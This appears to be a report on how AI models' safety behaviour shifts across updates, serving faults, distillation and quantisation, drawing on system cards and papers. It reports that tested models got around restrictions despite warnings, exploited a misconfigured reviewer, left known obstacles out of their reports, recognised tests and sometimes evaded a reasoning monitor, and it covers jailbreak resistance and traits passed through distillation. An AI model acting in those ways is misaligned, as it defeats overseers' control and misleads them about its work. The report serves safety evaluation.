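| GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | 90.1% |

The share of messages that broke policy fell from 14.8 to 3.3 per cent with the June update, then rose to 9.9 per cent in August. OpenAI called the August increase statistically significant but released the model because it had seen no increase in undesired responses in trials with users. It said it would continue monitoring and investigate why the two kinds of evidence differed.

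As with GPT-4o, OpenAI gave more weight to favourable user data than to a warning from another source. This time it published the warning, and the trials measured the specific harm instead of general approval. That makes the decision easier to defend, but the trials were too small to detect a doubling of a rare failure, so they are weak evidence against a test that found a threefold increase. However, the test uses deliberately difficult conversations and does not show how often failures occur in ordinary use.

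OpenAI did not repeat every test of dangerous capabilities for the August version of Sol. On two tests of biological design, the model scored 5.3 and 12.6 per cent, far below the warning levels of 30 and 90 per cent. OpenAI skipped a third test because its rule required a majority of the three to reach their warning levels, so the last result could not have changed the verdict. It ran the cyber tests on near-final checkpoints, and said it had added no training meant to improve cyber skills between those checkpoints and the launch. It skipped the tests of AI self-improvement because the August and July versions had similar general abilities. The decisions about the cyber and self-improvement tests depend on assumptions about what had changed.

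OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*) and brought them to ChatGPT on 7 October with an update it documented separately in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). The main published comparison compares the updated models with GPT-5.6, which ChatGPT users had before, rather than with the September versions. It therefore shows what changed for those users but cannot isolate the effect of the October update. The figures below come from Bao's (鲍) article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*.

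| Test | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6, October |
|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to requests about severe biological or chemical threats (Sol) | 0.954 | 0.980 |
| Safe responses to biology and chemistry requests with both good and harmful uses (Sol) | 0.945 | 0.971 |
| Runs that exploited a badly configured automatic reviewer (Sol and Luna) | 0.3% | 0% |
| Runs that got around a restriction despite a warning, at maximum effort (Sol) | 34% | 28% |
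| The same test (Luna) | 27% | 15.9% |

Sol and Luna also resisted multi-turn jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, regardless of how many attempts the attacker had. In coding tasks, they were much less likely to omit problems they had run into from their final answers. Safety scores for cyber requests stayed about the same, and Bao does not report a drop in any score.

These are improvements over the model people had been using, but getting around a restriction in 28 per cent of runs is still a high rate. OpenAI ran these tests without the product's outer controls. It warned that more intelligent models recognise tests more often. They also sometimes mistake an obstacle in a test for a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. Either could change a score without a matching change in how the model behaves in actual use.

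OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists another update to GPT-6 Luna, dated 29 October, which made the earlier October scores out of date. A customer who always used the newest version would have had reason to repeat tests twice within about six weeks of Luna's launch.

### Weaker jailbreak resistance in GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes GPT-6 Astra, the company's more capable model, as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in longer tasks. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, lost some of that resistance during development. The *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published in November 2026, reports that OpenAI noticed the regression and adjusted the refusal boundaries for high-risk requests in both GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol.

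A refusal boundary separates the requests a model answers from those it declines. Larch might explain how a nerve agent affects the body but refuse to discuss making one. If its developer moves the boundary so that Larch also declines questions about certain ingredients, a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary yields less useful information, but Larch also refuses some chemists with harmless questions. Moving the boundary does not necessarily remove the weakness that let the jailbreak work.

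In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) goes through OpenAI's findings one by one and argues that the adjustment only partly solved the problem. Other regressions remained. Both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading a monitor that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores may therefore hide a decline.

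A regression test detects only the kinds of decline it was designed to measure. OpenAI could catch the loss of jailbreak resistance before release because it already had jailbreak tests and results from an earlier model to compare. It had no such tests or earlier results for flattery in April 2025.

### Three serving faults at Anthropic

A model's answers can also get worse while its weights stay the same. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three separate faults that the company found in the systems that run the model. Anthropic runs Claude on chips made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and its standard is that users should get the same quality from all of them.

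From 5 August, the first fault sent about 0.8 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, which were set up for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load across servers made this far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. Once a conversation had reached a wrong server, later messages tended to go there too, so some users were affected much more than the average. About 30 per cent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong servers.

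The second fault began on 25 August with a wrong setting on servers that used Google's chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to words or characters that should have been very unlikely, so an English answer might suddenly include Thai, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. It affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 for about three days and Sonnet 4 for about eight, until Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

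The third fault was in how the software chose each next word. Claude calculates a probability for every possible token, keeps the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to, say, 99 per cent, and picks one of these at random. On Google's chips, some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers. Probabilities of 0.400 and 0.401 both become about 0.4004 in the 16-bit format, so two tokens could be tied in one step but not in another. When the steps disagreed, the software sometimes discarded the most likely token.

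Anthropic had worked around an early sign of this problem in December 2024. In late August 2025 it rewrote the code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, which it thought it no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens. That method sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on how many requests the chip was handling together and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed that the fault had affected Haiku 3.5, and thought it might also have affected some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests.

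Before such changes, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety tests, has engineers try the model, and releases the change to a small group first. None of these checks caught the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a wrong word in the middle of a task may not change the final answer. The tests are also noisy. If a fault ruins 0.8 per cent of answers, a benchmark score of 80 per cent drops to about 79.4. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of the score is about 1.3 points, so nobody would notice the drop.

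Anthropic was also not running its quality tests continuously on the servers that customers used, and tests that don't go through the faulty routing cannot detect it. The three faults were harder to identify from user complaints because they caused different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not at first connect them with the routine load change.

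Anthropic has since developed tests that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would run quality tests continuously on its live systems. It added a check for unexpected characters and replaced the approximate method with an exact one. The exact method also changed the output slightly. Anthropic warned that it might include different tokens near the cut-off, and that in rare cases customers might want to adjust their sampling settings.

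Pinning would not have protected a customer from these faults, because the dated version of Sonnet 4 ran on the same faulty systems. A customer can check for such faults by sending a fixed set of prompts to the pinned version every day and comparing the results. This would catch a large drop in quality, but a fault that affects fewer than one request in a hundred could go unnoticed for weeks unless it leaves an obvious trace, such as Thai characters in an English answer. The set should include some requests that the model ought to refuse. The first words of an answer often determine whether the rest is a refusal, so a fault in how the model chooses words could in principle weaken refusals, although Anthropic reported no such effect.

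## Smaller and distilled versions

An update usually replaces a model with another of about the same size. Developers also sell smaller models alongside their largest one, because a model with fewer weights needs less computation for each word and costs less to run. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra*, for example, suggests using Terra, which is half the standard price of GPT-6.1 Sol, for tasks such as reading invoices and entering their details into accounting software.

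A small model can come from distillation, from pruning a larger model or from a separate training run, and a name like "mini" does not indicate which. A separately trained model learned nothing from the larger model's refusals. A distilled model may have learned some of them, but several experiments from 2026 show that distillation from a safe teacher can make the student less safe.

### Three ways to distil a model

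A language model picks each token using probabilities computed from scores called logits. In classic distillation, the teacher and student models process the same text, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

If *z*<sub>i</sub> is the logit of token *i*, its probability is

*p*<sub>i</sub> = exp(*z*<sub>i</sub>/*T*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*z*<sub>j</sub>/*T*),

where *T* is the temperature, a setting that makes the probabilities more even as it rises. Suppose someone asks Larch a borderline question about chemicals, and only three words could begin the answer:

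| First word | Logit | Probability at *T* = 1 | Probability at *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 4 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| "Sure" | 2 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| "First" | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The teacher's choices rank in the same order at both temperatures, but at temperature 2 its second choices carry more weight in the student's training. Here the student learns that Larch might have answered the question, which it could not learn from a single written refusal.

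Hinton, Vinyals and Dean introduced the usual loss, the number that training tries to reduce, in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). With *q* for the student's probabilities and *y* for the correct next token in the text, it is

*L* = −(1 − α) log *q*<sub>y</sub> + α*T*² Σ<sub>i</sub> *p*<sub>i</sub> log(*p*<sub>i</sub>/*q*<sub>i</sub>).

The first part uses temperature 1 and rewards the student for predicting the correct token. The second uses the higher temperature for both models and measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when they agree. The developer chooses α to balance the two parts. Without the factor *T*², the second part would have less effect on training at higher temperatures.

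If Larch Mini gives the three words logits of 2, 2 and 0, its probabilities at temperature 2 are 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. The divergence is 0.12, or 0.48 after multiplying by *T*². The gradient for each logit is *T*(*q*<sub>i</sub> − *p*<sub>i</sub>), which comes to −0.49, 0.36 and 0.13. Training moves each logit against its gradient, so "Sorry" becomes more likely and the other two words less likely. In 2024, Google trained the 2-billion-weight and 9-billion-weight versions of Gemma 2 on a teacher's probabilities.

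A simpler method needs only the teacher's written answers. The developer gives the teacher a large set of prompts and fine-tunes the student to reproduce the answers, token by token. In January 2025, DeepSeek used this method to fine-tune existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, and named the results R1-Distill. The method works even if the teacher's owner keeps the probabilities secret, so outsiders can also use it to copy a model.

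In both methods, the student usually learns from text it did not write, but in use it has to continue its own text, including its mistakes. Suppose Larch Mini begins its answer to a harmful request with "Sure, here is". Larch would hardly ever begin that way, so Larch's answers contain almost no examples of how to recover from that opening.

On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the answers during training. The teacher then calculates its own probabilities at every position in each answer. After "Sure, here is", Larch might give a high probability to words that turn the answer into a refusal, and training makes Larch Mini more likely to write those words.

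This method often uses the reverse divergence, Σ *q*<sub>i</sub> log(*q*<sub>i</sub>/*p*<sub>i</sub>), which heavily penalises the student for favouring tokens to which the teacher gives very low probability. If there are two possible next words, and the teacher gives the harmful one a probability of 0.001 while the student gives it 0.3, the reverse divergence is 1.46, compared with 0.35 for the ordinary one. On-policy distillation takes more computation, because the student must keep generating new answers and the teacher must evaluate them.

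### Why refusals may not carry over

Developers distil models mainly to transfer skills, so the training prompts may consist mostly of mathematics, code and everyday questions, with few harmful requests for the teacher to refuse. A smaller student also has less capacity for subtle distinctions. It might learn to refuse a request that mentions a bomb but not the same request written in Swahili or as a story.

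The student can also stop refusing harmful requests that it refused before distillation. Developers often start with a small model that has already had safety training, and distillation changes the weights that store its refusals. If the new examples contain no harmful requests, the training loss does not rise when the student becomes more willing to answer them.

If a lack of harmful requests were the only problem, the developer could solve it by adding thousands of refusals to the training data.

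### Training on 28,000 answers to jailbreak prompts

In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's o1-mini about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages and fine-tuned three smaller models on its answers. They used LoRA, which reduces the computation needed for fine-tuning by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones, here about 0.5 per cent of the total.

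They then tested the students on 3,150 other harmful prompts, also in ten languages, six of which were not in the training data. GPT-4o judged the answers. The teacher gave an unsafe answer to 3.1 per cent of these prompts. The students all began with higher rates, and all three rates rose:

| Student | Unsafe answers before | Unsafe answers after | School mathematics before | School mathematics after |
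|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 70.4% | 62.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 60.6% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 92.1% | 87.5% |

When the researchers repeated the training with different random seeds, the increases for Gemma and Qwen persisted, with averages of 19.7 and 8.6 per cent. Llama's increase was not statistically significant. Llama gave fewer safe answers, but the judge classed more of the remaining answers as invalid rather than unsafe.

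The judge graded slightly more harshly than human reviewers on a sample of 300 answers, with a discrepancy of 4.6 per cent. This discrepancy is too small to explain Gemma's rise of more than 14 points. It matters more for Qwen's 3-point rise, but the same judge graded the model before and after training, so a constant bias would mostly cancel out.

Results for individual languages differed from the average. In Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, which have relatively little training text, Qwen's rate rose from 8.0 to 14.1 per cent. In Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, it rose from 2.7 to 4.4 per cent. Llama became slightly safer in four languages, including Swahili and Javanese, which were not in its distillation data. A developer that tested Larch Mini only in English could miss the largest changes.

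Model size alone does not explain the pattern. The smallest student, Gemma 2 2B, became much less safe. But the rate also rose by 6.8 points for a Gemma model with 12 billion weights, and by only 0.9 points for a Qwen model with 14 billion.

Zhang and colleagues suspected that the content of the teacher's answers caused the harm. An AI judge classed 57 per cent of the answers as simple refusals and 33 per cent as "boundary" answers, which were safe but discussed a sensitive subject, such as a controversial event in history. A weaker student may learn to discuss such subjects without learning where to stop. When the researchers removed the boundary answers, two of the students became safer than before distillation, which is good evidence that these answers caused much of the harm.

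They also proposed that the students may have amplified the teacher's occasional unsafe answers, or that training on such a narrow task may have erased earlier learning. The lower mathematics scores fit the second explanation, since the refusals should not have made the students worse at arithmetic. The evidence for amplification is less direct, because a teacher that fails on 3.1 per cent of test prompts may not have failed on the training prompts.

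The method is ordinary fine-tuning on text that another model wrote, so human-written answers of the same kind might have done similar damage. The size of the gap matters more to a tester than its cause, because the teacher's 3.1 per cent would have been a very poor estimate of Gemma's 21.6 per cent.

### Harmless data and the chat format

Distillation can also weaken refusals even when none of the training data is about safety. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled three small models on a public set of about 15,000 harmless instructions and answers. Each student came from the same family as its teacher and already had safety training. The loss gave equal weight to the dataset's answers and the teacher's full probabilities, and the temperature was not raised.

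The researchers varied the prompt template, the format that surrounds each instruction. They used either a chat template, which adds special markers where the user's message and the assistant's answer begin, or plain text with the same content. They tested every student in the chat format, as customers would use it, on several sets of harmful requests. The table gives attack success rates for the two sets with the largest changes.

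| Student and test | Before distillation | After, plain-text training | After, chat training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

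Training in the chat format was worse for safety in every row. Models of this kind have a pattern of internal activity that helps separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Chat training shifted this pattern in the students, and it then separated the requests less well. Plain-text training left the pattern mostly intact.

Distillation improved Gemma much less with plain text than with the chat format. Its score for how closely its answers matched reference answers was 22.4 before distillation, 23.6 after plain-text training and 30.2 after chat training. A developer that chose plain text for safety would lose most of the improvement it wanted from distillation.

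Much of the damage came from further training, with or without a teacher. Gemma fine-tuned on the same data in the chat format without distillation had an attack success rate of 53.2 per cent on SORRY-Bench, slightly higher than the distilled model's. For Llama on HarmBench, however, the rate was 22.5 per cent after fine-tuning alone and 39.8 per cent after distillation, so the teacher's probabilities seem to have added to the damage in that case.

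To find out whose format mattered, the researchers gave the teacher and student different ones. They concluded that the student's format was the main cause, but their figures for Gemma on SORRY-Bench point to a combination:

| | Teacher reads plain text | Teacher reads chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Student reads plain text | 19.2% | 16.9% |
| Student reads chat format | 18.3% | 51.4% |

Using the chat format for only the student was about as safe as using it for neither model. The rate rose sharply only when both used it. This may be because a student learns less overall from a teacher that uses a different format. If so, mismatched formats preserve refusals only by making distillation less effective, and the developer would need to compare the students' usefulness as well as their safety.

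### Refusals that survive further training

A student model that passes every safety test at launch may still become less safe when customers fine-tune it for their own work, as they often do with small models. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how such fine-tuning affects refusals.

The teacher, SafeLM, has 1.7 billion weights. Its developers built safety into pretraining by rewriting risky web pages as safer text, refusals or educational articles. It retains its refusal behavior well after later fine-tuning but does poorly on general ability tests. The student, SmolLM2, is the same size and had ordinary pretraining.

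The researchers distilled several versions of the student, gave each some standard safety training, and then fine-tuned each on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Attack success rates are averages over four sets of harmful requests.

| Model | Attack success before mathematics training | Attack success after | Average on four ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student with ordinary safety training, no distillation | 2.58% | 14.16% | 48.00% |
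| Student distilled on-policy from an ordinary safety-trained teacher | 1.78% | 15.82% | 48.12% |
| Student distilled on text written by SafeLM | 0.31% | 15.47% | 46.51% |
| Student distilled on-policy from SafeLM | 0.16% | 5.16% | 48.20% |
| SafeLM, after the same safety training | 0.16% | 0.80% | 27.42% |

Before the mathematics training, all the students looked safe. Afterwards, the rates for two of them rose from 1.78 and 0.31 per cent to more than 15 per cent, slightly worse than the student that had no distillation. The successful method needed both SafeLM as the teacher and the student's own answers as training text. It also kept the student's general ability, because 30 per cent of the combined loss came from ordinary examples of good answers.

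A launch test would hardly have distinguished the students at 0.31 and 0.16 per cent, but after the same harmless training, one became three times as unsafe as the other. If customers can fine-tune Larch Mini, its developer should therefore fine-tune a copy on a harmless task and repeat the safety tests on it.

The researchers also looked at points where the original student had written harmful words and measured how likely each trained model was to write the same words. On-policy distillation from SafeLM lowered these probabilities almost to SafeLM's level, while ordinary safety training had little effect on them. This fits the idea that a student needs correction on its own mistakes, and that ordinary training may teach it to begin with a refusal without changing much of what would follow.

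Shang and colleagues then used the small teacher to train larger students, Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights. SafeLM and Llama divide text into different tokens, so their token probabilities cannot be compared one to one. "Unsafe" might be one token in one model and two, "un" and "safe", in the other. The researchers therefore grouped tokens that covered the same stretch of text and compared the groups. After mathematics training, the larger students' attack success rates were 11.6 and 11.9 per cent, compared with 18.7 and 16.7 per cent for the same models with ordinary safety training. When the researchers instead matched tokens by position for the 3-billion-weight student, the rate was 23.6 per cent, so distillation with poorly matched tokens was worse than ordinary safety training.

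The SmolLM2 student kept its safety advantage when the researchers made harmful examples up to 10 per cent of the fine-tuning data. At 20 per cent it was no safer than the student with ordinary training, while SafeLM still resisted much better. The study also used only one safety-pretrained teacher, and all its models are far smaller than those behind the main commercial products.

The same approach can limit a student's knowledge. The researchers took a teacher whose developers had removed hazardous biology from its pretraining data, and used it to remove knowledge of that subject from a student with 7 billion weights. After mathematics training, the student's score on a test of this knowledge rose only from 31.3 to 32.0 per cent. A common method for deleting knowledge from a finished model gave a lower score at first, 28.1 per cent, but it rose to 36.3. The distilled student's greater stability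 came with lower general ability, averaging 51.4 per cent on other tests compared with 56.9.

### Traits passed through unrelated data

In these experiments, something in the training text or format could plausibly affect refusals. Cloud, Le and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a student can also pick up a teacher's traits from data with no visible connection to those traits.

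Researchers gave GPT-4.1 nano a system prompt saying that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that was not a plain list of numbers and fine-tuned an ordinary copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the rest. When asked in various ways for its favourite animal, the copy chose the owl about 12 per cent of the time before fine-tuning and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards.

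Harmful traits spread in the same way. The researchers fine-tuned a GPT-4.1 model to write insecure code, which also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They then had this model generate lists of numbers and removed any numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. A student trained on the filtered lists gave misaligned answers to nearly 10 per cent of open-ended questions. Students trained on numbers from ordinary teachers did so less than 1 per cent of the time.

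The effect depended on the models' starting weights and mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could pass preferences to each other, probably because both had started from the same checkpoint. This dependence on starting weights suggests that the lists did not contain a hidden message about owls, since any capable model should have been able to learn one.

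A simplified version of the researchers' proof shows why shared weights matter. Suppose a student has the starting weights, and a small change Δ to those weights produced the teacher. For any input, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about *J*Δ, where *J* is a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. If training reduces the squared difference between the outputs, its first step changes the student's weights by

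η*J*<sup>T</sup>*J*Δ,

where η is the learning rate. The product of this step with Δ is η‖*J*Δ‖², which is never negative, so a small step cannot lead away from the teacher's weights, whatever the input was. Imitating the teacher on number lists can therefore also bring the student closer to the teacher's views on owls. If the two models start from different weights, their outputs differ for many other reasons, and the argument no longer holds.

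Although the proof covers only one small training step and real training takes thousands of large ones, the experiments suggest that the effect can last. It should be weak or absent when a developer distils a large model into a smaller one with a different architecture, but it is more of a concern when one checkpoint writes training data for another from the same family. A student made by pruning its teacher might also be at risk, since it keeps many of the teacher's weights, but the experiments did not test this. In such cases, inspecting or filtering the data is not enough, and the developer has to test the student for any fault it suspects in the teacher.

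### How OpenAI tests its smaller models

OpenAI's 2025 GPT-5 system card focuses on the full-sized models and puts the standard safety results for the smaller ones in an appendix. The outside assessments by METR and Apollo Research covered the full reasoning model, so they are only indirect evidence about the mini and nano versions.

The differences between these sizes vary with the test. On HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult health conversations, the full reasoning model scored 46.2 per cent and its mini version 40.3. On short factual questions without web access, the gap was much larger:

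| Result on factual questions | Full reasoning model | Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 55% | 22% |
| Wrong | 40% | 26% |
| Declined to answer | 5% | 52% |

Mini gave fewer wrong answers than the full model because it declined to answer more than half the questions. When it did answer, it was wrong 54 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for the full model. Which model looks more reliable therefore depends on whether the "hallucination" rate is calculated over all questions or only those answered.

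Small models can also appear to behave better because they are less skilled. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna bypassed a restriction despite a warning less often than the larger GPT-5.6 Sol did. Luna may have been more inclined to respect the restriction, or it may have found fewer ways around it. To separate these explanations, a tester could tell both models they may bypass the restriction and compare how often each succeeds.

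OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers the flagship model Sol, the cheaper Terra, and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI treats all three as High capability for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risks, but none as High for AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). It adapted the safeguards to each model's abilities, so a jailbreak test of Sol's safeguards does not cover Luna's.

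OpenAI launched the two GPT-6.2 models, Astra and the smaller Sol, in November 2026. In the GPT-5.6 family, Sol was the name of the largest model. The risk ratings of the two GPT-6.2 models differed in one of three areas. Only Astra reached the High level for self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Both are rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical risks.

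A developer needs less evidence to put a small model in a high risk category than to put it in a low one. Wrongly assuming that Larch Mini is as dangerous as Larch leads the developer to add unnecessary safeguards, but wrongly assuming that it is safer may lead them to release a dangerous model with too little protection. A rating like Sol's for self-improvement therefore needs thorough tests of the small model itself.

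OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (26 October 2026) covers an earlier small model, GPT-6.1 Terra, which has no full card of its own. OpenAI calls Terra fast and efficient, but its inclusion in an addendum to Astra's card does not by itself show that it was distilled from Astra. The addendum gives new results for ordinary and difficult harmful requests, users under 18, images, jailbreaks, prompt injection, health and hallucinations. Some of its alignment tests check whether Terra respects warnings and automatic reviews, and whether it attacks a deliberately vulnerable target while working on a hard hacking problem.

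Terra's addendum covers somewhat different topics from OpenAI's update for GPT-6 Sol and Luna, published less than three weeks earlier. The update has a separate section on jailbreaks that take several turns, while the addendum has only a general section on jailbreaks. The addendum adds a section on harmful requests in agentic tasks, where the model takes actions as well as writing answers. That section suits a model OpenAI sells for operating computers, but resistance to long jailbreaks also matters because the model's tasks can run for many steps.

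| Smaller model | Tests or assessments repeated | Shortened, shared or omitted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini and nano | Standard safety tests and factual questions | Results mostly in an appendix; METR and Apollo assessed the full reasoning model |
| GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna | Risk ratings for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement | One card for the whole family, with safeguards adapted to each model |
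| GPT-6.1 Terra | Harmful requests, images, jailbreaks, prompt injection, health, hallucinations and alignment | An addendum instead of a full card; no separate section on multi-turn jailbreaks |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Risk ratings in the same three areas | One card with Astra, including a shared section on how attackers might misuse the models |

The shared cards present the larger and smaller models' results together, which makes it easier to see where two sizes differ. A reader of an addendum has to check whether the main card has a result for each missing test and whether that result should hold for the smaller model.

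Price also affects how dangerous a small model is. OpenAI reports that at medium effort, GPT-6.1 Terra matches GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional computer work, at a tenth of the price per token. Even a weaker model can be useful to an attacker at that price. Suppose Larch writes a working exploit in 20 per cent of attempts and Larch Mini in 5 per cent, but ten attempts with Mini cost as much as one with Larch. If Mini's attempts are independent and the attacker can easily check which ones work, ten attempts have a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one working exploit. For tasks like this, the developer should compare the two models at equal cost as well as on single attempts.

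## Quantised and otherwise compressed versions

A developer can compress Larch by keeping all its weights and storing each one less precisely, rather than training a smaller model. Outsiders can do the same to any model they download. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, points out that chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies of the model the developer tested. Often a third party made the copy with a single command, and nobody checked whether it still refuses the same requests.

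### Rounding the weights

Quantisation replaces each weight *w* with the nearest value on a coarse grid:

*Q*(*w*) = *s* · round((*w* − *z*)/*s*) + *z*.

Here *s* is the step between neighbouring values, and *z* shifts the whole grid up or down. Four bits can represent 16 whole numbers, for example −8 to 7. With a step of 0.1 and no shift, the grid runs from −0.8 to 0.7:

| Original weight | Stored number | Weight after rounding | Error |
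|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.70 | 0 |
| −0.22 | −2 | −0.20 | +0.02 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 | −0.04 |
| −0.33 | −3 | −0.30 | +0.03 |

A model multiplies its weights by inputs and adds up the results. If the inputs are 1, 2, 1 and 3, the original weights give −0.69 and the rounded ones give −0.60, an error of 0.09. Across billions of weights, many such errors cancel out, but some build up from one layer to the next.

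The largest weight determines the step. If the first weight were 7.0 instead of 0.70, the step would have to be 1, and the other three weights would all become 0. Conversion software therefore divides the weights into small groups, often of 64, and gives each group its own grid. Storing a 16-bit step and a 16-bit shift for every 64 weights adds half a bit per weight, so the 4-bit Larch takes about 39 gigabytes, compared with 35 for the rounded weights alone and 140 for the original.

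Some methods also round activations, the intermediate numbers that pass between layers. This can make the model faster, but it adds new errors with every input.

Developers can quantise a model after training or train it to work well with rounded weights. Quantising after training is quick. The simplest method rounds every weight to the nearest available value, while two popular methods, GPTQ and AWQ, first run sample text through the model and use the results to choose the rounded values. In the second approach, the software rounds the weights at each training step, measures the rounded model's errors and uses them to correct a more precise copy of the weights. If rounding 0.04 to 0 makes the answers worse, training can move the precise weight to 0.06, which rounds to 0.1. This approach often preserves more quality than quantising after training, but because it involves retraining, it can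 also change behaviour in ways that rounding alone would not.

Pruning can set individual weights, such as the 0.04 above, to zero, or it can remove whole neurons or layers. Developers often train a heavily pruned model further to recover lost performance.

### How a steady score can hide changed answers

Suppose Larch answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. The compressed version gets 40 of those wrong but gets 40 others right. Its score is still 70 per cent, although 80 answers have changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Researchers call these changes flips.

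*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) reports this pattern across many models and compression methods. Accuracy stayed within 1 per cent of the original in most cases, yet every quantisation method except one 8-bit method caused a significant number of flips. Larger models and easier tasks had fewer flips. When the researchers pruned Llama 2 13B, flips appeared before its accuracy changed.

A flip is most likely when the model's top answers have similar logits. If two answers have logits of 2.1 and 2.0, an error of 0.2 can reverse their order, but not if the logits are 5 and 2. This fits an earlier result, cited in *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026), that 4-bit conversion did the most damage where the original model already had low confidence. Changing the quantisation method may not help with these inputs. *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues,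 2025) compared pairs of 3-bit and 4-bit methods on models with 7 to 70 billion weights and found that the errors fell largely on the same texts, with an average correlation of 0.82.

Repeating a conversion can also produce a different model. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026), 8-bit image-recognition models that were as accurate as their originals still differed from them in 2.4 to 4.1 per cent of decisions. Two conversions that differed only in the sample images used to set the quantisation grid disagreed with each other about as often. A label such as "4-bit Larch" could therefore refer to several models that behave differently.

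Refusals may be among the answers that flip, because whether a model refuses depends heavily on the first few words of its answer. If Larch begins its answer to a borderline request with "Sorry" 52 per cent of the time and "Sure" 48 per cent, a small error from compression can make "Sure" the more likely opening. Ordinary benchmarks contain few harmful requests, so their scores would hardly change.

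Rounding can also undo small changes from late in training, when models learn to refuse. If safety training moves a weight from 0.07 to 0.12, both values round to 0.1 and the change disappears. If it moves a weight from 0.14 to 0.16, the rounded values are 0.1 and 0.2, so the change becomes five times as large. Rounding could therefore erase some parts of the safety training and exaggerate others.

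The same effect may explain a result about unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular information from a model. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments by Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues in which up to 83 per cent of the unlearned information came back after quantisation. This suggests that a compressed model can sometimes do things the original could not. A developer that used unlearning to remove dangerous knowledge needs to repeat the knowledge tests after compressing the model.

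Some refusals also flip when the weights have not changed. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested unmodified models repeatedly with different random seeds and temperatures, and found a flip rate for Llama 3.1 8B of 5.1 per cent of prompts at temperature 0 and 23.6 per cent at temperature 1. If a compressed model changes its decision on 10 per cent of prompts, a tester needs to know how many decisions would have changed without compression.

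### Experiments that found large losses

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether a good quality score can replace a safety test. The study compared 51 combinations of model and format, using six models with up to about 7 billion weights. The formats were 4-bit AWQ, 4-bit GPTQ and seven levels of GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers. Kadadekar measured quality partly with BERTScore, which compares a model's answers with reference texts. The safety tests covered plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, truthfulness and bias.

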